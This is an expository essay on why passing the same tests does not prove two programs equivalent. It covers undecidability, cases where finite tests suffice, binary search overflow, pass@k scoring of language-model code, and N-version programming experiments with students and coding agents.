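# Why passing the same tests does not prove two programs equivalent, and what this means for grading code written by language models

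## What functional equivalence means and what a test suite checks

Two programs are functionally equivalent when they show the same observable behaviour on every permitted input. A test suite is a finite list of inputs, each with some way to judge the output. Programmers rely on test suites because running a program on a few inputs is easy, whereas proving how it behaves on all of them is hard, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Most published scores for code written by large language models are also based on test suites, with a program counted as correct if it passes every test.

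Two programs can pass the same tests without being equivalent. Explaining precisely why takes a few definitions, and much depends on their details.

### Permitted inputs and observable behaviour

Researchers mostly agree that two programs are functionally equivalent if they give identical outputs for all possible inputs. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for equivalence checking, uses this definition, and *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same wording. This definition leaves open which inputs are possible and what counts as output.

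Whether two programs are equivalent depends on which inputs are allowed. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) gives the example of two functions that check whether a number is prime. Given a negative number, one stops with an error and the other returns False. The two can still be equivalent if callers may pass only positive integers, but not if callers may pass anything. Sometimes the task specifies the allowed inputs. An exercise in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) asks for the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a non-empty list of integers, so it does not matter what a solution does with an empty list. Often, though, no one has written down which inputs are allowed, and people discover that they disagree only when two programs behave differently on a disputed input.

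Behaviour is harder to define. It includes the value a program returns and, usually, the errors it raises and its side effects, such as changing a file or sending a message. Running time may or may not count. Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) compares two loops that check whether two arrays (numbered lists of values) are equal element by element. One loop always runs to the end, and the other stops at the first mismatch. Both give the same answer for every pair of arrays, so Dijkstra considered them equivalent in the sense that they have the same "net effect" and, to begin with, in no other sense. That sense is enough for most purposes, but not when the arrays hold a password and a guess, because an attacker can time the second loop to learn how many elements at the start of the guess are correct.

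A program that runs forever on some input isn't equivalent to one that halts on it, but testers can't wait forever to see whether a program halts. They set a time limit instead, and can't distinguish a slow program that exceeds it from one that would never halt. In programming contests, the time limit is part of the task. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a system Google DeepMind built for such contests, uses the term "slow positives" for programs that compute the right answer too slowly but still pass the tests.

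Li and colleagues had to define equivalence separately for each kind of program in their collection. For one set of C programs, they require the same internal state at every corresponding point of the run. For programs that run on graphics processors, they require only the same mathematical result, ignoring rounding errors. For short machine-code programs, they compare only the contents of the designated output registers. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore be equivalent under the graphics-processor rule but not under a rule that compares every bit, because computer arithmetic on fractions rounds at each step.

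None of these choices is wrong, but someone has to make them, and which one makes sense depends on how the program will be used. Allamanis and Yin found two programs that count how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case, but disagree on certain Greek words. The Greek letter sigma has a special lower-case form at the end of a word, and only one of the programs accounts for it. This difference matters to a company selling the software in Athens, but a teacher marking a student exercise could ignore it.

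### Oracles, references and specifications

A test case is one input together with a way to judge the output, which testers call an oracle. A test suite is a finite set of test cases. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input the "test oracle problem". The simplest oracle is a stored answer, such as 49 for input 7. Another is a reference program, whose behaviour the new code is meant to match. The tester runs both programs on the same input and compares the outputs. An oracle can also be a specification, which states what a program must do on every permitted input, for instance "return the list in ascending order, with the same elements".

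Tests can err in two ways. In a false pass, the code passes but is wrong or not equivalent to the reference. In a false fail, the tests reject acceptable code. The literature also uses other names for these errors, sometimes with opposite meanings. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*, from ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, calls a false pass a "false negative" because the test failed to detect a defect. The AlphaCode paper calls it a "false positive" because the tests marked a wrong program as right.

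Equivalence to a reference program is different from correctness against a specification. The spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 treated 1900 as a leap year, which it was not. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, Excel made the same assumption so that it could use the same numbering of dates. On this point, Excel is equivalent to Lotus 1-2-3 but wrong about the calendar. A test suite that took its expected dates from Lotus 1-2-3 would pass Excel and fail a spreadsheet that had the calendar right. Failing the correct spreadsheet would be a false fail if the customer wanted correct dates, but not if the customer wanted old files to open unchanged.

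A program can also be correct without being equivalent to the reference, because a specification may allow several outputs for one input. If a task asks for the positions of certain elements in any order, then [3, 4] and [4, 3] are both correct, but a program that returns one isn't strictly equivalent to a program that returns the other. Correctness and equivalence to the reference coincide only when the reference is correct and the specification allows exactly one behaviour for each input.

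### Why a finite suite cannot establish equivalence

Suppose a test suite leaves some permitted input u untested. We can write a program that matches the reference on every input except u, where it returns something else. This program passes every test that the reference passes, but it isn't equivalent to the reference because it differs on u. The same argument applies to any suite that leaves out even one permitted input, however long or well chosen the suite is.

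The exercise by Chen and colleagues about odd elements in even positions comes with three worked examples: [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] gives 9, and [30, 13, 24, 321] gives 0. Positions count from zero. With those three examples as the suite, this Python program passes:

```python
def solution(lst):
    if lst == [1, 1, 1]:
        return 0
    total = sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
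    return total
```

The right answer for [1, 1, 1] is 2. If a tester adds that list to the suite, this program fails, but a program that uses the same trick with [1, 1, 3] still passes, and this can be repeated indefinitely.

An input on which two programs behave differently is a distinguishing input, and a single one is enough to disprove equivalence. Agreement on some inputs proves nothing about the others, so testing alone can prove equivalence only by covering every possible input. This is easy for a function of one true-or-false value, which has two possible inputs, but quickly becomes impractical for larger input sets. Dijkstra considered a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that program testing can serve "to show the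 presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He was discussing testers who treat a mechanism as a black box, feeding in inputs and looking only at outputs, and his remedy was to reason from the program's internal structure.

This argument shows that a false pass is always possible while some input remains untested, but not that false passes are common. The five-line program above is wrong on [1, 1, 1] because someone who knew the suite planted the error, and programmers and language models don't normally write code that way. They do make mistakes that happen to fall outside the tests. For example, someone who translates the exercise into Java and keeps the condition `x % 2 == 1` gets a program that skips negative odd numbers, because in Java the remainder of −3 divided by 2 is −1. The three examples don't catch this mistake because none of them contains a negative number. How often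 such mistakes go undetected depends on the people or models that write the code and on the particular tests, so it can't be determined by logic alone.

Measurements vary widely. Allamanis and Yin had a language model search for inputs that distinguished generated Python programs from a benchmark's reference solutions. Among programs that had passed the benchmark's own tests, it disproved equivalence for 24%, or about 18.7% after a correction for differences that didn't matter to the task. But they had prompted the models that wrote the programs for varied solutions with a wide range of mistakes, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens when a model is asked simply for a correct solution. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, looked for false passes among programs that two models wrote for 342 small tasks, and confirmed none. This is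 only limited evidence that false passes are rare, because confirming one required a model to find a failing input and prove formally that it failed, and most of the programs that passed the tests were neither proved correct nor proved incorrect.

### Binary search, an error that no one planted

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that can't contain the value, and repeating. The program keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, that mark the part still in play. There are two common ways to compute the middle:

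```java
mid = (low + high) / 2;
mid = low + (high - low) / 2;
```

In school arithmetic, the two formulas give the same number, rounded down. An ordinary Java integer has 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647 (2³¹ − 1), so a larger sum wraps around to a negative number. The second formula avoids the problem because it never adds the two positions.

The two versions agree on every array of up to 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) elements and can disagree on larger ones. In an array of 2³⁰ elements, the last position is 2³⁰ − 1, so `low + high` is at most 2³¹ − 2, which just fits in a Java `int`. With one more element, the last position is 2³⁰, and a search for a value found only there eventually sets both `low` and `high` to 2³⁰. Their sum, 2³¹, wraps to −2³¹, and halving that gives −2³⁰. Java raises an error because an array position cannot be negative. The second formula gives 2³⁰, so that version finds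 the value.

The first version was in Java's standard library. Joshua Bloch, who wrote it, recounted in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that the error was there for "nine years or so" before it broke someone's program. (Bloch gave the threshold as 2³⁰ elements, which is one too low for the code as printed. A later OpenJDK bug report, *Arrays.binarySearch does not work for arrays larger than 1<<30*, gives it correctly; `1<<30` is Java notation for 2³⁰.) The original report, preserved by OpenJDK (2004), includes a short program that searches an array of 1.1 billion bytes for a value in the last position. It should have printed 1099999999. Instead, it computed the sixth midpoint as −1064671149 and crashed.

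The first version can fail at array lengths above the threshold, which are about half of all the lengths a 32-bit integer can express. Testers never reached those lengths because they use short arrays. An array of a billion elements takes at least a gigabyte of memory, and Bloch noted that such sizes were inconceivable in the 1980s, when Jon Bentley published the same midpoint calculation in the textbook *Programming Pearls*. Bentley also proved the program correct, but his proof assumed that the line computes the average of two numbers, which is always true for mathematical integers but not for machine integers.

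Memory remains an obstacle even for people who know about the error. The Java developers' regression test for it, *Big.java* (Buchholz, 2006), was still part of Java 25. According to a comment in it, a proper test "requires too much memory". By default it runs on arrays of 1,071 elements, where the old code would pass. A companion file, *BigBinarySearch.java* (Buchholz, 2006), avoids this problem for a related function that searches lists and had the same fault. It builds a list that reports a length of 2³⁰ + 47 but stores only its few non-zero entries. A distinguishing input can therefore take very little memory to construct, once someone knows which lengths trigger the fault.

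### Pass@k

Researchers once scored generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. Chen and colleagues, who built OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, objected that programs with very different text can be functionally equivalent, and that a similarity score can't account for all of them. They proposed running the code instead. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model receives a description of a function, writes the body, and gets credit if the code passes every test.

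Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The usual score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests, averaged over the problems. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n of programs for each problem (they used 200), count the number c that pass, and compute

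$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs in which none passes. For example, if two of five programs pass, three of the ten possible pairs contain no passing program, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. For k = 1, the formula gives the share of programs that pass, here 0.4. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

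Amrollahi and colleagues note that current models have nearly saturated HumanEval, and that its successors, which cover repairs to real software and command-line work, still judge programs by a finite set of checks. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses the same formula with hidden tests and describes pass@1 as "unbiased functional correctness". The estimate is unbiased for the share of programs that pass the tests, but not for the share that are correct, because a false pass raises the score as much as a correct program does. Drawing more samples only measures the inflated share more precisely. A large k can increase the inflation. In pass@100, a problem counts as solved if any of a hundred attempts passes, so a model that never solves it correctly still has a hundred chances at a false pass.

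## Why no algorithm can decide equivalence, and when finite tests are enough

The program that returned 0 for [1, 1, 1] passed its suite because its author had seen the tests. Suppose instead that the tester sees both programs first and has plenty of time to choose the inputs. If both programs always halt, one test is then enough to judge correctly whether they are equivalent. If they differ, the tester can choose an input that gives different outputs, and if they are equivalent, any input will do. But no algorithm can find such a test for every pair of programs.

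### From halting to equivalence

A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. The proof that it is undecidable goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s and takes only a few lines. Suppose someone had written a function `halts` that takes any program with its input built in and always correctly returns True or False. Then someone else could write this:

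```python
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        while True:
            pass
```

If `halts(contrary)` returns True, `contrary` loops forever, and if it returns False, `contrary` stops at once. Both answers are wrong, so no such function can exist.

Equivalence is undecidable because an algorithm for it would also solve the halting problem. Take any program M and any input x, and build two new programs:

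```python
def P(n):
    return 1 if halts_within(M, x, n) else 0

def Q(n):
    return 0
```

The function `halts_within` runs M on x for n steps and returns True if M has stopped by then. It always finishes, so P and Q are total programs, meaning that they halt on every input. If M never halts on x, P returns 0 for every n and is equivalent to Q. If M halts after 5,000 steps, P returns 1 for every n from 5,000 up and is not equivalent to Q. So P and Q are equivalent exactly when M never halts on x, and an algorithm that could decide whether they are equivalent could also decide whether M halts on x.

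M could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and P and Q are equivalent exactly if he was right. An algorithm that decides equivalence would settle the conjecture without any new mathematics.

Undecidability means that no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, but it is often easy to tell whether a particular pair is equivalent. For example, `n + n` and `2 * n` are equivalent for whole numbers. Automatic tools have also proved that certain Windows device-driver routines always return. Still, an equivalence checker that never gives a wrong answer must give up or run forever on some pairs.

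### Rice's theorem

Few people need to know whether their program always returns 0, as Q does, but Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour (which inputs it halts on and what it returns), and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide which programs have it. Rice's result does not cover properties of a program's text or running time, and algorithms can decide some of these. An algorithm can read the text to see whether it contains a loop, or run the program on input 0 for 100 steps to see whether it stops by then.

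The same idea proves that no algorithm can recognise programs that square their input. Given a program M and an input x, we can build a program that takes a number n, runs M on x, and then returns n². This program squares its input if M halts on x and otherwise never returns anything. An algorithm that recognised squaring programs would therefore solve the halting problem. The construction also works with a payroll program in place of the squaring, so a tester can't avoid undecidability by choosing a simpler reference program. Correctness against a specification is undecidable too, as long as some programs meet the specification and others don't.

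Equivalence remains undecidable even if we accept only programs that always halt, unlike the squaring program in this proof, which may run forever. For any reference program R that always halts, we can write a program that, on input n, returns R(n) if M hasn't halted on x within n steps and R(n) + 1 if it has. This program also always halts, and it is equivalent to R exactly when M never halts on x. Equivalence is undecidable for some restricted languages too, such as general database queries.

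### What a search can and cannot confirm

A tester can search for a difference between two total programs by running both on 0, 1, 2, and so on until their outputs differ. The search eventually finds a distinguishing input if one exists, but it never ends if the programs are equivalent. A tester who has reached a billion without finding a difference can't tell whether the programs are equivalent or differ on some larger input.

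Calude, Jurgensen and Legg (2000), in *Solving Problems with Finite Test Sets*, used nearly the same construction as P and Q to prove that no algorithm can compute a search bound large enough to reveal any difference between two programs. Suppose an algorithm could take any two total programs and return a number B such that, if the programs differ, they differ on some input up to B. We could then decide whether they are equivalent by running both on every input up to B and checking whether they agree, but no algorithm can decide equivalence.

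The first distinguishing input can be enormous even when the programs are short. M can count down from 10¹⁰⁰ and stop in two lines of code, and P and Q then agree on every n below 10¹⁰⁰. A program that finds and outputs the first distinguishing input is only a little longer than P and Q themselves, so in principle that input is bounded by the largest number that any halting program of that length outputs. Logicians call this maximum the busy beaver function, and it grows faster than any function that an algorithm can compute. Calude and colleagues add that a tester who had checked enough cases might not be able to tell that they were enough.

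William Howden called a set of tests reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. In *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (1976), he proved that no algorithm can produce a finite reliable set for every program. This holds even if the algorithm can inspect the program before choosing the tests, so it is a stronger limit than the one on finite suites chosen before the faulty program is written.

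Programs that may run forever are even harder to compare. Let T be a program that ignores its input, runs M on x, and then returns 0. If M halts on x, T is equivalent to Q; otherwise T never returns anything. A search that could confirm every difference between programs would therefore confirm that M never halts on x whenever that was true. We could then solve the halting problem by running that search and M side by side. A search that could confirm every equivalence would also let us solve it, using P and Q. So in general, no search can be relied on to confirm either equivalence or a difference.

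Logicians classify such questions by how many times the wording switches between "for every" and "there is". Two total programs are equivalent if, for every input n, their outputs are the same. We can check any single n by running both programs, so the question is in the class Π⁰₁. If the programs might not halt, equivalence means that for every input n and every number of steps s, if one program has halted on n after s steps, there is a number of steps t after which the other has halted with the same output. This "for every" followed by a "there is" puts the question in the class Π⁰₂.

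Equivalence is Π⁰₂-complete, which means that an algorithm can translate any other question in that class into a question about whether two programs are equivalent. Even an imaginary device that answered every halting question correctly couldn't decide equivalence. A tester with this device could eventually find any difference but couldn't confirm that there is none, just like someone comparing total programs without it.

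### Finite inputs and finite computers

Amrollahi and colleagues emphasise that the finiteness of a test suite and undecidability are separate limits. The first applies to people who learn about a program only by running it, while undecidability applies to every algorithm, including one that reads the source code.

Equivalence can be decidable but impractical to check by testing every input. For two total programs that each take one 64-bit integer, it is decidable because we could try all 2⁶⁴ inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, this would take about 585 years.

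A test suite can sometimes cover every possible input, although Amrollahi and colleagues conclude from such numbers that it is always smaller than the set of inputs. A 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion values, which take 4.3 seconds to test at a billion tests a second. Testing every value of a 64-bit integer takes 585 years at that rate, but only about five hours on a million processors that each run at that rate. With a second 64-bit input, the same million processors would need about 10¹⁶ years.

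Undecidability matters in practice even though every real computer has finite memory. Finite memory does make halting and equivalence decidable in principle. A deterministic machine with finite memory has finitely many possible states, so if left to itself it must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. We could, in principle, wait for the repetition. Marvin Minsky pointed out in 1967 that this helps very little, because the number of states is so large. A machine with a million two-state parts, equivalent to only 125 kilobytes of memory, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with about 300,000 digits.

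The objection is partly right, because computing time often limits an equivalence checker long before undecidability does. Equivalence is decidable for programs without loops on fixed-size integers, but every known general method takes exponential time in the worst case. Equivalence on one machine is also a weaker property than equivalence on all machines. The two versions of binary search were equivalent on computers with too little memory for an array of a billion elements, but not on later computers with enough memory for one.

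### Polynomials

Finite tests can prove equivalence over infinitely many inputs if the tester already knows something about the programs. Here is a program that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(n + 1):
        s += i
    return s
```

Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, and someone proposes to replace it with the formula n(n + 1)/2. If the tester knows that both compute polynomials in n of degree at most 2, three tests can prove them equivalent for every whole number n from 0 up. Both give 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 3 for n = 2, so the difference between the two polynomials is zero at three points. That difference has degree at most 2, and a polynomial of degree at most 2 with more than two roots is zero everywhere. For polynomials of degree at most d, the same argument requires d + 1 points.

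Three tests are enough only if the formula is known to have degree at most 2. The formula n(n + 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2) has degree 3, and it passes the tests at n = 0, 1 and 2 but gives 12 instead of 6 at n = 3. The kind of arithmetic also matters. With ordinary numbers, a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, but on 32-bit integers that wrap around, 2³¹ · x has degree 1 and is 0 for every even x, which is half of all inputs.

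With more than one variable, a non-zero polynomial can have infinitely many zeros: xy is 0 whenever x is 0. A grid of test points with d + 1 values for each variable is still enough, but for ten variables and degree 10 this comes to 11¹⁰ points, or about 26 billion. Random inputs are much cheaper. Suppose two different polynomials in k variables have total degree at most d, and the tester picks the value of each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the chance that the test misses the difference:

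$$\Pr\left[P(r_1,\dots,r_k) = Q(r_1,\dots,r_k)\right] \le \frac{d}{|S|}$$

For degree 10 and a set of 1,000 numbers, one random test misses the difference at most 1% of the time, and three independent tests all miss it at most one time in a million. This is not quite a proof, but the tester can make the chance of error as small as desired. Because the probability comes only from the tester's random choices, the bound holds even if someone designed the two polynomials to be hard to tell apart, as long as that person couldn't predict those choices.

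### Machines with a known number of states

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol determine its output and its next state. A ticket gate is a simple example, and the control logic of many larger programs also works this way.

Short input sequences are enough to tell states apart, even though there are infinitely many sequences. We can group the states of an n-state machine by how they respond to single symbols, then regroup them by how they respond to sequences of two symbols, and so on. If adding a symbol splits no group, adding more symbols won't split any either. Since n states can form at most n groups, any two states that behave differently do so on some sequence of at most n − 1 symbols. To compare two machines with n and m states, we can treat them as one machine with n + m states, so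 any difference shows up within n + m − 1 symbols.

*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gives a procedure, which testers now call the W-method, that needs fewer tests than trying every sequence of that length. It checks whether a design with n states is equivalent to the correct machine when the tester has only a specification of that machine and an estimate m of the largest number of states it might have. The test suite combines two sets of input sequences. One set takes the design to each of its states and then along each transition out of that state. The other set, W, contains, for each pair of states, a sequence that makes them respond differently, so the outputs identify the state the machine had reached.

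If m equals n, the suite consists of every sequence in the first set followed by every sequence in W. If m is larger, the tester also inserts every possible string of up to m − n symbols between them. Chow proved that a design with the right output on all these sequences is equivalent to the correct machine, provided that the correct machine really has no more than m states. (He also assumed that neither machine has redundant or unreachable states.)

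One of his examples is a program that prints only the comments in a text, the parts between `/*` and `*/`. The design has four states and three kinds of input: a slash, an asterisk and anything else. If the correct machine also has at most four states, the method needs 18 sequences of no more than five symbols. The general bound for two four-state machines is seven symbols, and trying every sequence of that length would take 2,187 sequences. In a process-control module with five states and four inputs, 48 sequences revealed an error that a tester could have missed even after exercising every pair of consecutive transitions.

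The tester has to judge how large m should be, and a cautious, high estimate requires many more tests. For a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs, Chow needed about 400 sequences, assuming that the correct machine also had seven states. Allowing for two more states would multiply that by about 18², to roughly 130,000. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. A ticket gate that jams on the thousandth coin has about a thousand states, and a test suite designed for ten can easily miss the fault. Chow applied the method only to control logic, because very few real programs have data handling that also fits into a small number of states.

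The approach also works for specifications that allow more than one output. In *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines*, Huang and Peleska (2021) represented a requirement as a state of a reference model, an input, and a set of acceptable outputs. They proved that a program that passes one of their exhaustive test suites satisfies the requirement, even if another passing program produces different outputs.

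### A list of possible programs

Finite tests are enough when the tester knows that the new program is one of a finite list of programs that halt on every input. For each program on the list that isn't equivalent to the reference, some input rules it out, so a suite needs at most one test per candidate. Usually one test rules out many candidates. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a technical report from Virginia Tech, bounds the expected number of tests by the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a million candidates, the base-2 logarithm is about 20.

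Some lists of candidate programs need many more tests. Suppose the reference program always returns 0, and candidate number i returns 1 on input i and 0 everywhere else. Each candidate then needs its own test, so no finite suite is enough if there are infinitely many candidates. *A Recursion Theoretic Approach to Program Testing* (Cherniavsky and Smith, 1987) compares testing with learning a program from examples. Learning is easier in cases like this. A learner who guesses "always 0" until a 1 appears, and then names the matching candidate, is right from some point on and doesn't need to know when that point has come, whereas a tester does.

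Even for a finite list, no algorithm can find a sufficient suite every time. For example, if the list contains only P and the reference is Q, running both programs on a sufficient suite would show whether M halts. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) make the general point in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that if an automatic method can generate such suites for a set of programs, then equivalence is decidable for those programs, because we can run any two of them on the suite and see whether they agree.

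Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin examined the connection in more detail in 1982. In *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, Bergadano and Gunetti use their term "adequate" for a test suite that, given a list of alternative programs, rules out every one not equivalent to the program under test. Their procedure for building such a suite starts with no tests. At each step, it picks an alternative that agrees with the program under test on all the tests so far and looks for an input that separates the two. If such an input exists, the procedure adds it as a test. Otherwise the two are equivalent, and the procedure removes the alternative from the list. The suite is adequate when no program left on the list agrees with the program under test on every test. This works if equivalence is decidable for the programs on the list. Where it isn't, Bergadano and Gunetti search for a separating input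 until a time limit runs out, so their implementation can wrongly treat two programs as equivalent when they differ only on rare inputs.

In practice, testers aren't given a list, so they usually rely on an assumption about programmers instead. Budd and colleagues' competent programmer hypothesis is that a program by a competent programmer who understood the task is either correct or close to a correct program. Under this assumption, the tester creates many versions of the program, called mutants, by making small changes such as replacing a "less than" with a "less than or equal to". The tester then looks for tests that expose every mutant that isn't equivalent to the original. Real programs can contain several mistakes at once, so the method also relies on the coupling effect, a term from *Hints on Test Data Selection* by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978). They observed that tests that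 uncover simple errors are often effective against much more complex ones.

Budd and colleagues proved a stronger result for some restricted kinds of program. One kind consists of LISP programs that only take a list apart and put some of the pieces together again, without loops or unnecessary steps. One test is enough to distinguish such a program from all others of its kind, provided that the program returns a result and every item in the input is different. If the input is [a, b, c] and the output is [c, a], we can see where each piece came from.

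Budd and colleagues also studied decision tables, in which each rule lists the answers to some yes-or-no conditions and the actions to take. A table with 20 conditions has 2²⁰ possible inputs, just over a million. If it has ten rules, no more than 400 tests are needed to distinguish it from every other table with the same conditions and actions. This result requires, among other things, that no two rules have the same set of actions. When they dropped that requirement, they found two tables that agreed on eight inputs but disagreed on another, even though the eight inputs were enough to expose every mutant of one of the tables.

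### Tests and assumptions

Bernot, in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, reduces all such guarantees to one formula, in which hypotheses about the program, together with success on the tests, are equivalent to correctness. Stronger hypotheses permit a smaller suite. If the tester assumes that the program is correct, the suite can be empty, while a tester who assumes almost nothing has to try every input. If a program passes the tests and later turns out to be wrong, one of the hypotheses was false, provided the tests judged its outputs correctly.

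Passing tests therefore proves equivalence only together with an assumption about which programs are possible. Most testers never write this assumption down. People who tested binary search on short arrays assumed that a search that works on a thousand elements also works on a billion. Anyone who treats a language model's program as correct because it passed a benchmark's tests is making a claim about the model similar to the competent programmer hypothesis, which was about people.

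### Checking a proof

A proof can replace the assumption, because it works from the program's text. For the program that adds up the numbers from 0 to n, the tester had to know in advance that it computes a polynomial of degree at most 2, but a proof by induction doesn't need this. For n = 0, both the loop and the formula n(n + 1)/2 give 0. Going from n to n + 1 adds n + 1 to the loop's result. It adds the same amount to the formula's value, because n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. So if the loop and the formula agree for one number, they agree for the next, and since they agree for 0, they agree for every n.

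A formal proof is a finite list of steps like these, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Because the list is finite, checking every step always comes to an end. The checker only has to decide whether this particular proof is valid, not whether any two programs are equivalent. Some benchmarks now require such a proof along with the code. Amrollahi and colleagues describe the advantage as "sound acceptance, not complete decision", meaning that the checker accepts only programs that meet the specification, but some correct programs may never get a proof. The specification itself still has to be right. Bernot gives the example of a proved factorial program that accepts negative numbers and loops forever on them.

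A computer can generate every possible proof in order of length and check each one, so if there is a proof that two programs are equivalent, it will eventually find one. But in any formal system that proves only true statements, some equivalent pairs of total programs have no proof. If every such pair had one, we could search for a proof and for a distinguishing input at the same time. One of the two searches would always succeed, so we could decide whether any two total programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do.

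The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, shows that a proof can be much harder to find than to check. Calude and colleagues express the hypothesis as an inequality that must hold for every positive whole number n. A program can check the inequality for any single n, and the hypothesis is true if and only if that program is equivalent to one that always returns True. Huge computer searches found no counterexample but couldn't settle the question. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, completed a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), one independent checker checked the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

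## Independently written versions of one program: what passing many tests does support

Tests on random inputs rarely prove equivalence, but they give evidence about how often a program goes wrong. We can calculate the strength of that evidence and compare the calculation with how real programs behaved in an experiment from the 1980s. Researchers took 27 versions of one program, each of which had passed 200 random tests, and ran them all on a million more.

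### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The experiment was about N-version programming, in which separate people or teams write N versions of a program, a computer runs all of them on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. Airbus already used a two-version form in the slat and flap controls of the A310, which disconnected if the versions disagreed. The method works best if the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

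Some engineers also wanted to use agreement as an oracle. They would run two versions on many inputs and assume the output was right whenever the two matched, so nobody had to work out the right answers.

Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes even when they work separately. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a Pascal program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and produced 241 true-or-false results for each input.

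Each student got 15 worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a version as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed.

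Six versions never failed. The other 21 failed on between 2 and 9,656 inputs, and the average failure rate over all 27 was about 0.07%. These were good programs, but they often failed together. At least two versions failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures, estimates that independent failures would have produced 127 such inputs. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations above that estimate, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

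About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but rounding can change the result in borderline cases. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180° as well as 0°. That mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first failed whenever the second did.

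### The dispute

Knight and Leveson's main critic was Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the method as a controlled process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules that keep the teams apart. He and his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, not this process. They also objected that the task was too small to allow much diversity and that the acceptance testing was inadequate. They pointed to a UCLA study that had found very few identical faults.

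Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but hadn't reported how often versions failed on the same input. These two measures can differ greatly. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, faults in unrelated parts of two programs sometimes caused failures on the same inputs. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs that had likewise rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. That study used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics was on its team.

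They concluded only that failures weren't independent for this one problem, so reliability figures calculated by assuming independence could be far too optimistic. Critics made this conclusion sound broader than it was. They never claimed that voting was useless, and their data show that it helped. Groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single version. But the individual failure counts imply that if the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one input in a million.

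The critics were right that one small program written by students can't settle how versions behave in general, but they had no measurements showing independence. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in a million further tests. Versions again failed together, with two or more failing on 429 inputs, where independence predicts about 115.

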